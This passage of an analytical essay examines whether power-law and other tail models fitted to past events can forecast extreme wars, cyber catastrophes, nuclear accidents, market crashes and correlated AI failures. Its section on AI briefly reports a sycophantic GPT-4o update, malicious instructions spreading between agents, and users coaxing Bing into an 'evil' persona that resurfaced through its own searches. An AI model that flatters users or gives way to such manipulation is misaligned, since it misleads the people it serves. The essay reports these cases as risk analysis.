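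Clauset counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He simulated alternative histories by keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the recorded ones. Of these histories, 62% included a 64-year period with five or fewer large wars.

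That test lets the quiet period fall anywhere in the 181 years, which makes a long peace easy to find. People who believe in the long peace mean specifically the period after the Second World War. Of the 95 wars, 24 were large, and 38 wars began after 1945, by the count in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). As a rough calculation, if each of those 38 had a 24-in-95 chance of being large, five or fewer would be large only about 6% of the time. This calculation makes the period look more unusual than it is, because scholars started to discuss a long peace only after noticing one. The record is probably weak evidence that something changed.

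If large wars kept starting once every 12.8 years, about half as often as before 1940, Clauset's test would also need about another 100 years to find the difference statistically significant. If there had been no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been a few decades shorter, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine ruled that out. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years and adds that a model with information about who fought and why might need less time. He accepts that something may have changed, but argues that the change can't have been dramatic.

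*Apparent decline of war*, a news item from before Clauset's study, presents the case for a real decline. Annual battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s, and scholars such as John Mueller and Joshua Goldstein thought this might last. Proposed explanations include the growing difficulty of raising large armies, more accurate weapons and states finding peaceful ways to resolve disputes. These explanations are probably the best part of the case, because researchers can study them without waiting a century for more wars. The 90% figure is less convincing, because it starts from years that include the Chinese civil war, which caused over a million battle deaths from 1946 to 1949, and because one very large war could reverse the decline.

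Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, divide war deaths by world population. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline. He also sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. The right measure depends on the question. If the population doubles and war deaths stay the same, each person's risk halves, but a war that kills ten million people is as likely as before.

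### Two thousand years of conflict

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected data on 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. They found no clear decline in war, even after scaling old death tolls up to today's population. Large wars appear to have started at a constant rate over the last 500 years, for which the data are better.

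Many of the death tolls are little more than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million. To test how much this matters, Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly replaced each death toll with a random number between its lowest and highest estimates, and the tail exponent barely changed. They did this 100,000 times, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which includes the study as a chapter.

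The tail is so heavy that the mean appears to be infinite, as Cirillo also writes in *Forecasting* (2020). But no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the number of deaths, y, before fitting a curve:

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

H is the world population, 7.2 billion in 2015, and L is the smallest death toll that counts as a conflict. For small wars, z is almost the same as y. A war that killed 10% of humanity would have a y of 720 million and a z of about 760 million. For a war that killed half of humanity, z would be about 5 billion, and for one that killed everyone it would be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb could then fit an ordinary power-law tail to z and convert the result back into deaths.

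The estimated mean is finite and at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts. Most of the difference comes from wars larger than any that have happened. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the world's population, so nobody can check the part of the curve that the correction depends on.

### Do small and large wars come from the same process?

Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied how wars grow, using yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. A war could become large by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time or escalating. They found that escalation was essential, because simulated wars without it were never deadly enough to match the historical record. Deaths sometimes rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and equally large falls are about as common.

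One study found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. Fitting a power law to small civil wars would therefore probably overestimate how often enormous ones occur. For wars between states, the study gives some support to using one curve for all sizes, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only 97 year-to-year changes in 18 conflicts.

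### A cyber catastrophe every 206 years?

The record of cyber catastrophes is much shorter. Henderson and colleagues started from a list of 24 events in about 30 years that each cost at least $800 million. Only six were from the last decade, too few to fit a tail, so they added smaller events from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They used a language model to identify claims that shared a cause, such as the same software failure, and found over 150 events with at least two victims. They checked 300 of the linked claims by hand and found four errors.

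Insurance claims don't reveal the full cost of an event, because insurers pay nothing below the deductible or above the policy limit. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured size by the number of insured organisations that filed a claim, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. They fitted a power law with a density exponent of 1.74, or a tail exponent of 0.74, which implies an infinite mean unless something cuts the tail off. An event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. (The paper prints the exponent in this step as −1.74, but the answer is correct for −0.74.)

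The goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law (p = 0.52). Across resampled versions of the data, a log-normal and a power law with a cutoff each fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

They refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and averaged the waiting times. The largest event in the claims was the 2023 breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program:

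| Size compared with MOVEit | Average wait | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same size | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

If a MOVEit-sized event costs $2 billion, one 100 times as large would cost $200 billion. Henderson and colleagues find this reassuring because five natural disasters have each cost over $100 billion in the last 20 years.

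However, averaging the waiting times makes the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose two curves are equally plausible, and one implies a wait of 50 years and the other 1,000. The average wait is 525 years, but the chance of an event next year is the average of 2% and 0.1%, or about 1 in 95. The 206 years is also an average wait, and the standard deviation is three times the mean, so the effect could be large. Using only the exponent of 0.74, and starting from one MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years, would give about 127 years.

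The last row also looks wrong, because its average wait should be above 1,500 years. For any collection of pure power laws, the average wait must grow by at least as large a factor from 100 to 1,000 as from 10 to 100.

Converting victims to money adds more uncertainty. The four events known to have cost about $1 billion or more were all among the ten with the most victims, so the two measures are clearly related. But CrowdStrike, the costliest at $1.7 billion, ranked third by victims, and CDK Global ranked seventh. If costs grow as the number of victims to the power 1.25, for example, an event 100 times as costly needs only 40 times as many victims, and it should happen about twice as often as it would if costs were proportional to victims. Costs could also grow more slowly than victim numbers. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per stolen record is lower in large data breaches.

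They also compared the curve with the list of past catastrophes. According to the curve, an event ten times the size of MOVEit should happen once every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the list includes nine such events in the last 28 years, and the curve puts the chance of nine or more at about one in a million. Henderson and colleagues respond that 82% of the listed losses occurred between 1998 and 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as CrowdStrike.

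These are reasonable explanations for the mismatch, but they also make it harder to believe the 206-year estimate. If the rate changed that much after 2004, five years of claims are a poor basis for estimating the next two centuries. The check is also not very informative if its result depends on whether the baseline is $1 billion or $1.7 billion.

Henderson and colleagues assume that small and large events follow the same distribution. Their data support this up to the size of MOVEit but can't show whether it holds for events 100 times larger. They point out that during the NotPetya attack in 2017, companies not yet infected switched off their computers as news spread. Reactions like this could make the tail lighter, while a war between states with strong cyber forces could make it heavier.

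### When a small p-value is bad news

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) studied losses in decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on blockchains) to find out when emergency powers, such as the power to pause a program, are worth having. They identified 601 technical exploits in which such powers could have helped, with total losses of $9.6 billion. They conclude that the losses follow a power law, and report an exponent of about 1.33 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.150 (p < 0.001).

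Elem and Talmon don't state which hypothesis they tested. If they ran the usual goodness-of-fit test, their small p-value is evidence against a power law rather than for it. The statistic of 0.150 means that at some loss size, the observed and fitted shares of losses differ by 15 percentage points, while chance would rarely produce a gap above 6 points with 601 losses. They may instead have rejected another distribution, such as an exponential, but that would not confirm a power law either.

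They also don't say whether 1.33 is the tail exponent or the density exponent. If it is the tail exponent, a loss ten times as large is about 21 times as rare, and the mean is finite. If it is the density exponent, the tail exponent is 0.33, so a loss ten times as large is only about twice as rare, and the mean is infinite.

The losses provide a rough check on the exponent. If all 601 followed a power law, the 50 largest would typically account for about half of the total with a tail exponent of 1.33, and almost all of it with an exponent of 0.33. According to Elem and Talmon, fewer than 50 exploits caused about 80% of the losses, which fits neither exponent well. Their practical point, that a few huge exploits cause most of the damage, is true whichever curve is right.

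They left out ten collapses, including those of the Terra currency and the FTX exchange, because no emergency pause could have prevented them. That makes sense for their question, but the collapses cost $61.8 billion, more than six times as much as all 601 exploits. Anyone who used this curve to estimate the sector's worst possible loss would therefore have excluded the worst losses.

### How long would a test take?

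If a forecaster expects an event once every T years, about 3T years must pass without one before the absence is significant evidence that the forecast was too high. (The chance of no event in that time is about 5%.) For the forecasts above, this gives:

| Event | Expected wait | Years without one needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber event as large as MOVEit | 4 years | 13 |
| Attack as deadly as September 11, power law, 2,000 attacks a year | 16 years | 49 |
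| Cyber event 10 times as large as MOVEit | 28 years | 83 |
| Attack as deadly as September 11, log-normal, 2,000 attacks a year | 47 years | 140 |
| War as deadly as the Second World War | 161 years | 480 |
| Cyber event 100 times as large as MOVEit | 206 years | 620 |

A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong much sooner, because one or two events may be enough. If two cyber events 100 times the size of MOVEit happened in the next ten years, hardly anyone would still believe the forecast of a 206-year wait. But people would have to agree on how to measure the events. Clauset and Woodard specified the number of deaths, the decade and the number of attacks per year, so there is little to argue about afterwards. Henderson and colleagues would first have to decide whether "100 times" refers to victims or dollars, and how much MOVEit cost.

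Analysts can also test a curve on less extreme events, which happen more often. For example, they could fit a curve to the cyber claims from 2020 to 2024 and predict how many events in the next five years will have at least half as many victims as MOVEit. A wrong prediction would be a good reason to distrust the 206-year estimate, but a correct one would be much weaker support for it, because the curve could be accurate at that size and still be far off for events 100 times as large as MOVEit.

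## Can the largest events have causes of their own?

A curve that fits every recorded event can still be wrong about larger events if they have a cause that the recorded ones lack. Didier Sornette, who studies financial and natural disasters at ETH Zurich, calls such events dragon kings. "King" refers to royal fortunes, which are larger than the distribution of everyone else's wealth would predict, and "dragon" refers to an animal unlike any other.

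Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that some of the largest events are produced by a different mechanism from smaller ones. This contradicts a common interpretation of power laws, in which events of all sizes share one mechanism and a great earthquake is just a small earthquake that did not stop. In a material under stress, for example, small cracks release bursts of energy whose sizes follow a power law. Then one crack runs through the whole piece and releases far more energy than any earlier burst.

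A dragon king is an event that is implausibly large under the power law fitted to the other events and that is produced by a different mechanism. Size alone is not enough, because an event can also be that large by chance.

In most of the mechanisms Sornette proposes, such as synchronisation, many parts of a system start to act together. Earthquake faults and brain cells build up tension and release it at a threshold, and each release can set off others. The sizes of the releases follow a power law if the links between the parts are weak or the parts differ a lot, but much of the system can release at once if the links are strong and the parts similar. Sornette cites an experiment in which researchers gave rats a drug that strengthens the links between brain cells. Seizure energies followed a power law in 9 rats on low doses, while 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses also had an excess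 of very large seizures.

Another mechanism is positive feedback, as when investors sell because prices are falling, which pushes prices down further. A system can also cross a threshold, after which a small change in conditions moves it into a completely different state.

### How large is too large?

If 100 events are drawn from a power law with a = 1 and a minimum size of 1, the largest has a median size of about 145 and the second largest about 60. The chance that any of the 100 reaches at least 10,000 is only 1%, so if the largest event on record were that size, a second mechanism would look plausible.

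However, the true exponent may be lower than 1, since an estimate from 100 events has a standard error of about 0.1. The chance of such an event rises to 2.5% at a = 0.9 and 6% at a = 0.8. The analyst may also have picked this record because of its outlier. Among 20 unrelated records with no second mechanism, there is an 18% chance that at least one contains an outlier this extreme.

The conclusion also depends on how plausible the second mechanism was beforehand. Suppose that mechanism would produce an event of this size in half of all such records. An analyst who gave it a 5% chance before seeing the event should now give it about 73%, and one who gave it 1% should now give it about 34%.

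Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, designed two tests for this situation. The DK-test has four steps:

1. Sort the events from largest to smallest and take the logarithm of each.
2. Calculate the gap between each event and the next one down.
3. Multiply the first gap by 1, the second by 2, and so on. If all events follow one power law, these products have the same average, 1/a.
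4. Divide the average of the first r products by the average of the rest, where r is the number of suspected dragon kings. A ratio far above 1 is evidence for them.

In the example, if the second-largest event is 60 and the other products average 1, the ratio is ln(10,000/60), or 5.1. Using only the 20 to 30 largest events, as Pisarenko and Sornette suggest, gives a p-value of about 0.01. When only one event is suspect, the result depends mostly on how much larger it is than the second-largest event. Under a power law, the largest event is at least k times the second largest with probability 1/kᵃ.

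Their other test, the U-test, fits a power law without the suspected dragon kings and calculates how likely an event of each rank would be to reach its observed size. In both tests they treat a p-value below 0.10 as a sign of a dragon king, so about one in ten records without any will appear to have one. They also choose which events to test by looking at a plot, which leads to more false alarms. When they applied the tests to city sizes, London barely qualified as a dragon king on the U-test (p = 0.098). Moscow and St Petersburg qualified only on the DK-test.

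Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, showed that outlier tests can fail badly when the assumed curve is wrong. They simulated records of 30 events with no outliers, drawn from a tail somewhat heavier than the tests assume. About half the time, a standard comparison did not reveal that the curve was wrong. In those cases, the outlier tests gave false alarms 30% to 50% of the time instead of 10%.

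### Nuclear accidents

The main evidence for dragon kings in accident records comes from nuclear power. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 that killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of damage. They measured severity as total cost in 2013 dollars, counting $6 million for each death. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the combined cost of all 174 accidents.

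Around 1980, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the median cost of nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. Better safety measures may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing the worst ones. Companies may also have reported more of the small accidents, which alone would lower the median.

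Fukushima's cost alone is little reason to call it a dragon king. It cost five or six times as much as Chernobyl, the second most expensive accident, but with a = 0.55 the largest event is at least that many times the size of the second largest about 40% of the time. Wheatley and colleagues tested the three most expensive accidents together with the DK-test and got p-values of around 0.1.

The evidence from radiation is stronger. Wheatley and colleagues measured releases on a logarithmic scale, where each step means ten times as much radiation. Of the 15 largest releases, 11 are between 3.5 and 5 on this scale. The other four, from Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym (a Soviet accident in 1957), are between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that above a level of about 5, each failure causes others until nobody can control the accident.

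Wheatley and Sornette ran several tests on these releases. The mixture test compares a single power law with a power law plus a separate cluster of large events:

| Test | p-value, 15 largest releases | p-value, 20 largest releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture test | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| DK-test, four suspects | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Largest release alone | 0.48 | 0.84 |

They prefer the mixture test because the others are weak at detecting clusters. That is a good statistical reason, but they had already seen the cluster when they chose the test. The two papers report identical estimates for the mixture model but different p-values (0.04 and 0.01). As a rough check, a single power law fitted to all 15 releases would put four or more of them above 7 about one time in ten. The empty stretch between 5 and 7 is harder to explain by chance, but 15 releases are very few to establish a separate mechanism.

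Which events count as dragon kings also depends on whether severity is measured in radiation or money. Three Mile Island is in the radiation cluster, but Fukushima cost about 60 times as much.

Wheatley and colleagues estimate that an accident at least as costly as Fukushima should happen about once every 75 years. Their estimate uses a tail exponent of 0.4 for accidents above $1.1 billion, which gives a heavier tail than an exponent of 0.55. Using 0.55 throughout would give about one such accident every 120 years. The 0.4 comes from five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19, so it isn't statistically distinguishable from 0.55.

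Some nuclear experts object that past accidents may not be representative of future ones, because reactors differ and the industry changes its designs and procedures after each major accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers also learn from accidents, and they detected no difference in accident costs between the 1980s and the period from 1990 to 2014. But the 59 accidents since 1980 are too few to detect a moderate change in the tail, and the shift around 1980 shows that the pattern can change.

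### Is the event unusual, or is the curve wrong?

Sornette has also studied stock-market crashes, which he measures as drawdowns, the total loss over a run of falling prices. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in a day about once every four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, but crashes of that size have happened many times around the world. Sornette and his colleague Johansen found a curve that fits about 99% of Nasdaq drawdowns, and they rejected at 99.9% confidence the hypothesis that the largest few follow the same curve.

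Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, reanalysed Nasdaq drawdowns from 1971 to 2000. When they fitted the same kind of curve to all 1,543 drawdowns, almost all of the largest 10% deviated from it. So many events are unlikely to be exceptions, so the curve was probably wrong. When they fitted the curve to the tail, leaving out the top 1%, even the largest drawdowns were consistent with it. They got a similar result for losses from US catastrophes. The three largest losses included those from Hurricane Andrew and the September 11 attacks. Two of the three seemed to be outliers from a curve fitted to all the losses, but none was an outlier from a power law fitted to the tail.

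Even a real outlier may not come from the kind of mechanism Sornette describes. Wheatley and Sornette found outliers among the within-day price falls of 8 of 11 stock-index contracts. On the American contracts, the largest came from the "flash crash" of May 2010, which they attribute to instability within the market. On five European contracts, the largest came on the day of the London bombings in July 2005.

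Outliers can also result from mixing data from different periods. Wheatley and Sornette compared 14 epidemics that each killed over 10,000 people with smaller epidemics since 1960, and classed all 14 as outliers. But 13 of the 14 happened before 1960, so the result may mostly reflect improvements in medicine and sanitation.

### Tails that thin out

The largest events can also be smaller than a power law predicts. Pisarenko and Sornette call such events negative dragon kings and treat a p-value above 0.90 as a sign of them. They can occur because the system is finite. A fire stops when the forest runs out, and an epidemic slows when few people remain to infect.

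For the same reason, power laws fitted to wars or pandemics probably overstate the chance of human extinction. A power law with a = 1 implies that half of all events that kill more than 4 billion people would kill more than 8 billion, which is roughly everyone. The true probability of killing more people than exist is zero, but how much this matters depends on the shape of the curve near that limit.

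Under the power law, one in 100 events that kill at least 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, would kill at least 8 billion. If the events in that top 1% kill everyone, each event that kills at least 80 million has a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction. If the power law instead describes only events that kill fewer than 8 billion, each has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing more than 99% of people. No record includes events near this limit, so we have to choose between these two versions using knowledge of what stops a war or a pandemic.

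The argument is weaker for causes that are absent from the record. Suppose someone believes there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone this century. They can't have derived this from a power law with a = 1, because that power law would also imply an average of five events this century that each kill at least 1% of humanity. They must have a specific mechanism in mind, and showing that tails thin out for wars does little to refute that mechanism.

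### Are dragon kings predictable?

Sornette claims that some dragon kings are predictable, and the book chapter *Prediction* (2010) explains why. If all events follow one power law, nothing distinguishes an event that will become very large from the small events around it. But if a separate mechanism produces the largest events, it may leave traces as it builds up.

The evidence is most convincing for materials. Engineers gradually increase the stress on composite pressure tanks for rockets, listen to the cracking, and use how quickly it accelerates to estimate when the tank will burst. According to Sornette, the European aerospace industry uses this method routinely. The method is easy to test because engineers can burst many similar tanks and compare the results with their predictions.

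Predictions about markets are much harder to test. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette reports that his group gave successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls in Chinese share prices. But a list of successes doesn't show that the method works. If one market in ten crashes in any given year, about four of 40 randomly chosen warnings will be right. A fair test would need a complete list of warnings, each published in advance with the predicted date and size of the crash, and a count of the crashes the group missed.

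Sornette adds that two-thirds of the outlying drawdowns were crashes that followed large bubbles. This is consistent with his theory, but a forecaster also needs to know how many large bubbles ended without a crash. And an event with a separate cause can still come without warning, since share prices presumably showed no sign of the London bombings beforehand.

### Could many AI systems fail together?

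Two of these mechanisms, thresholds and synchronisation, also appear in work on AI. In Perrier's toy model of a threshold, a parameter such as computing power varies at random and causes heavy-tailed losses once it crosses a critical value.

But the derivation contradicts itself. The theorem requires the largest losses to occur just past the threshold, while in the formula that follows, losses grow with distance from the threshold. How heavy the tail is then depends on how the parameter varies. If the parameter has a maximum, the loss does too, so the threshold alone doesn't make the tail heavy.

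Synchronisation is a more serious concern, because many companies use the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing infrastructure.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies have one in an average year, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in 10 million. Now suppose a tenth of each company's risk comes from a flaw in a model they all use. Each company's risk is still 1% and the long-run average is still 10 failures a year, but about once in 1,000 years, all 1,000 companies fail together.

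Ten years of records would have a 99% chance of not including the joint failure. They would show about 9 failures a year instead of 10, which is far too small a difference to reveal the flaw. A curve fitted to the yearly totals would not reveal it either.

Trout and colleagues describe several ways such failures could start. A provider can release a bad update. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. A flaw in a shared tool can expose everyone who uses it, and researchers found one that affected all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Some attacks work on models from many developers, and malicious instructions can spread from one agent to another.

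Agents can also create positive feedback loops without any shared flaw. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out again.

There are also reasons to expect smaller failures. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, developers patch flaws quickly, and most applications have a backup from another provider. Backups help less when a model keeps giving plausible but wrong answers than when it stops working, because nobody knows to switch. Trout and colleagues report that attacks on flaws common to all models have so far been only demonstrations, and that failures among interacting agents have not caused catastrophic losses.

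As with cyber losses, insurance claims would show only part of the cost of such a failure, because some insurers exclude widespread outages at model providers and limit policies to tens of millions of dollars. It would be more useful to know how many deployed systems depend on each model, cloud company and tool, but Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically. These counts would show how many systems a shared failure could affect, though not how likely such a failure is.

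## Why did financial risk models calibrated on calm years fail in crises?

Banks' models of trading losses failed badly in 1998 and again in 2007 and 2008. Banks could not blame a shortage of data, as researchers who study wars or nuclear accidents can, because they recorded gains and losses every day. They also hired mathematicians to model those gains and losses, and stood to lose billions if the models were wrong.

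Most of these models estimated Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, usually 1% or 5%. A bank can calculate it by applying the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days to today's portfolio and sorting the results. The fifth-largest loss is roughly the 99% VaR. The bank can instead assume that daily returns follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) and estimate only their standard deviation, which traders call volatility. The 99% VaR is then 2.33 standard deviations.

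Either way, the bank assumes that tomorrow will resemble the days in its window. Suppose returns are normal with a daily volatility of 0.5%, so the 99% VaR is 1.16% of the portfolio. If volatility rises to 2.5%, losses will exceed 1.16% on about 32% of days. The VaR rises as volatile days enter the window, but how fast depends on the method. The table compares a plain 500-day window with a method that gives each day 94% of the weight of the day after it:

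| Trading days since volatility rose | VaR, 500-day window | Chance of a larger loss | VaR, recent days weighted | Chance of a larger loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2% | 32% | 1.2% | 32% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 30% | 4.0% | 5% |
| 25 | 2.1% | 20% | 5.2% | 2% |
| 125 | 4.4% | 4% | 5.8% | 1% |

With the plain window, the VaR is still far too low after five weeks of turmoil. It then stays too high long after markets calm down, until the volatile days drop out of the window.

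### Counting the exceptions

Banks test their VaR by counting exceptions, the days on which they lose more than the VaR. This is called backtesting, and an accurate 99% VaR should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) made the count part of international bank regulation. Banks multiplied their VaR by at least three to get their required capital, and by more if they had too many exceptions:

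| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if losses exceed VaR on 1% of days | Chance if they do so on 3% of days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 13% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4–3.85 | 11% | 65% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 22% |

A model that produces exceptions at three times the intended rate has only about a one in five chance of landing in the red zone in a given year. The Basel Committee knew the test was weak but preferred it to relying purely on regulators' judgment.

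The test also counts exceptions regardless of when they happen, so four in one week give the same result as four spread over a year, although a cluster suggests that the model has stopped tracking the market. *Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009), a university press release, reports that regulators' tests did not detect VaRs that responded poorly to large market swings. The rules penalised banks for too many exceptions but not for too few.

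The Swiss bank UBS had both problems. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a trade-press article, it had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. An accurate model would produce fewer than one a quarter on average. An accurate model would also have had only about a one in 500 million chance of going eight years without an exception, so UBS's VaR must have been much too high for most of that time. Because it had no exceptions, the bank would have been in the green zone for all eight years.

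The same article gives counts for American banks that used a 95% VaR, which should produce about three exceptions a quarter. Bear Stearns had ten, which would rarely happen by chance if its model were accurate. Goldman Sachs had five, which could easily be chance. Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt a year later, had three, as an accurate model would predict. *Exceptions to the rule*, another trade-press article, concludes that exceptions can't be used to predict bank failures. Like minor injuries at a refinery, exceptions are frequent enough to count but can have little to do with what destroys the company.

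Other large banks, like UBS, went from too few exceptions to too many. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that large banks' VaRs were highly conservative before the crisis, while exceptions during it were excessive and clustered. A later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that the VaRs were too conservative again afterwards.

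### Long-Term Capital Management

The most famous failure before 2007 was Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that opened in 1994 with prominent financial economists among its partners. It earned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996. The official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets.

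At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which left it with $4.8 billion of capital. It apparently did not reduce its positions. By the end of August 1998, the fund had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. At that ratio, a 4% fall in the assets' value would wipe out the capital.

LTCM was mostly betting that the extra return investors demanded for holding risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets, and the extra return they demanded grew instead. LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, which was 44% of its capital but only about 1.4% of its assets. Its positions were too large to sell quickly, and 14 financial firms invested $3.6 billion in September to prevent its collapse, in exchange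 for 90% of the fund.

The President's Working Group reports that losses in individual markets greatly exceeded what was probable under models "estimated during more stable periods." The models also underestimated how many markets would fall together. LTCM had spread its money across many countries, but it was making much the same bet in all of them.

### How unlucky is 25 standard deviations?

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". One of its hedge funds had lost 27% since the start of the year. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often such losses would happen if returns were normally distributed. A loss of 3 standard deviations would happen about once in three years, one of 5 about once in 14,000 years, one of 8 less than once in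 the history of the universe, and one of 25 about once in 10¹³⁵ years.

Somebody could defend the bank by saying that real returns have heavier tails than a bell curve. Dowd and colleagues reply that this makes no practical difference, because moving the decimal point by a hundred places would still leave the probability negligible. But a power-law tail can move it much further than that. The table below compares a normal curve with Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a curve with a tail exponent of 3, scaled to the same standard deviation. It shows the average wait for a loss of 25 of the old standard deviations:

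| Actual volatility | Normal curve | Heavy-tailed curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As estimated | 10¹³⁵ years | 300 years |
| 5 times the estimate | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times the estimate | 8 months | 4 months |

A heavy tail alone could explain one such day, but not several in a row. If days are independent, even two in a row should happen only about once in 20 million years under the heavy-tailed curve. Volatility must therefore have been far above the estimate, whatever the shape of the tail.

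Taleb reports in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that at least two of LTCM's partners blamed a "10 sigma" event, a loss of 10 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²³ under a normal curve. Such a loss is much better evidence that the curve is wrong than that the fund was unlucky. Suppose an analyst is 99.9999% sure that returns are normal, and thinks such a loss would have a one in a million chance if they are not. After seeing the loss, the analyst should put the probability that returns are normal at about 1 in 130 billion.

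### Safe securities at UBS

UBS's largest losses came from securities that its VaR treated as almost riskless. The bank bundled mortgage-backed securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are divided into layers. Investors in the junior layers lose money first, and those in the most senior layer lose only once the others are exhausted. The senior layer had the top credit rating, AAA, and paid so little interest that it was hard to sell, so UBS kept it.

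The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports that UBS held $50 billion of these senior layers just before the crisis. Its staff considered them "VaR neutral", so they didn't appear in key internal risk reports. Most business lines also had no limit on the total amount they could hold. UBS wrote down $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, about half of it on the senior layers.

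The ratings relied heavily on mortgage records from years when US house prices had mostly risen. When prices rise, borrowers who can't pay can usually sell or refinance, so even bad loans cause few losses. Suppose 5% of borrowers default and lenders lose 20% of each defaulted loan. The pool loses 1%, and a senior layer that loses money only after the pool has lost 20% looks extremely safe. If house prices then fall, so that 50% of borrowers default and lenders lose half of each defaulted loan, the pool loses 25% and the senior layer loses money too. The number of defaults and the loss on each one both rise when house prices fall, and no amount of data from years of rising prices would show how large the combined loss could be.

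UBS also ran stress tests, but it based them on historical statistics and discarded more severe assumptions as unrealistic. Staff thought they could sell the senior layers at short notice, but that proved impossible when everyone wanted to sell.

### When the measure changes the risk

The models failed for three reasons. Analysts sometimes used a probability distribution with too thin a tail, and they often used data from a period that didn't represent the one they were forecasting. A low value-at-risk (VaR) estimate can also change how banks behave, which changes the risk.

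*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models a market in which banks may hold more assets when measured risk is low. Suppose a fund with $10 million of capital may hold any portfolio whose daily VaR is at most $1 million. At a volatility of 0.5%, it can hold $86 million of assets. If volatility rises to 2.5%, the limit falls to $17 million, so the fund has to sell 80% of its assets before it loses any money.

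One fund can probably sell without affecting prices much. If many banks sell at once, prices fall, which reduces the banks' capital and raises measured volatility, so they have to sell again. Unrelated assets can fall together because the same banks own them. Danielsson and colleagues compare this feedback to London's Millennium Bridge, where pedestrians adjusted their steps to a slight sway and made it much worse.

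In a model by Danielsson and colleagues, well-capitalised banks initially make markets calmer by absorbing small shocks. As measured risk falls, banks borrow more, which makes a crash worse. The data from the calm period are accurate, but they are a poor guide to the crash because the calm helped to cause it. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that risk models tend to underestimate risk in calm times and overestimate it in crises.

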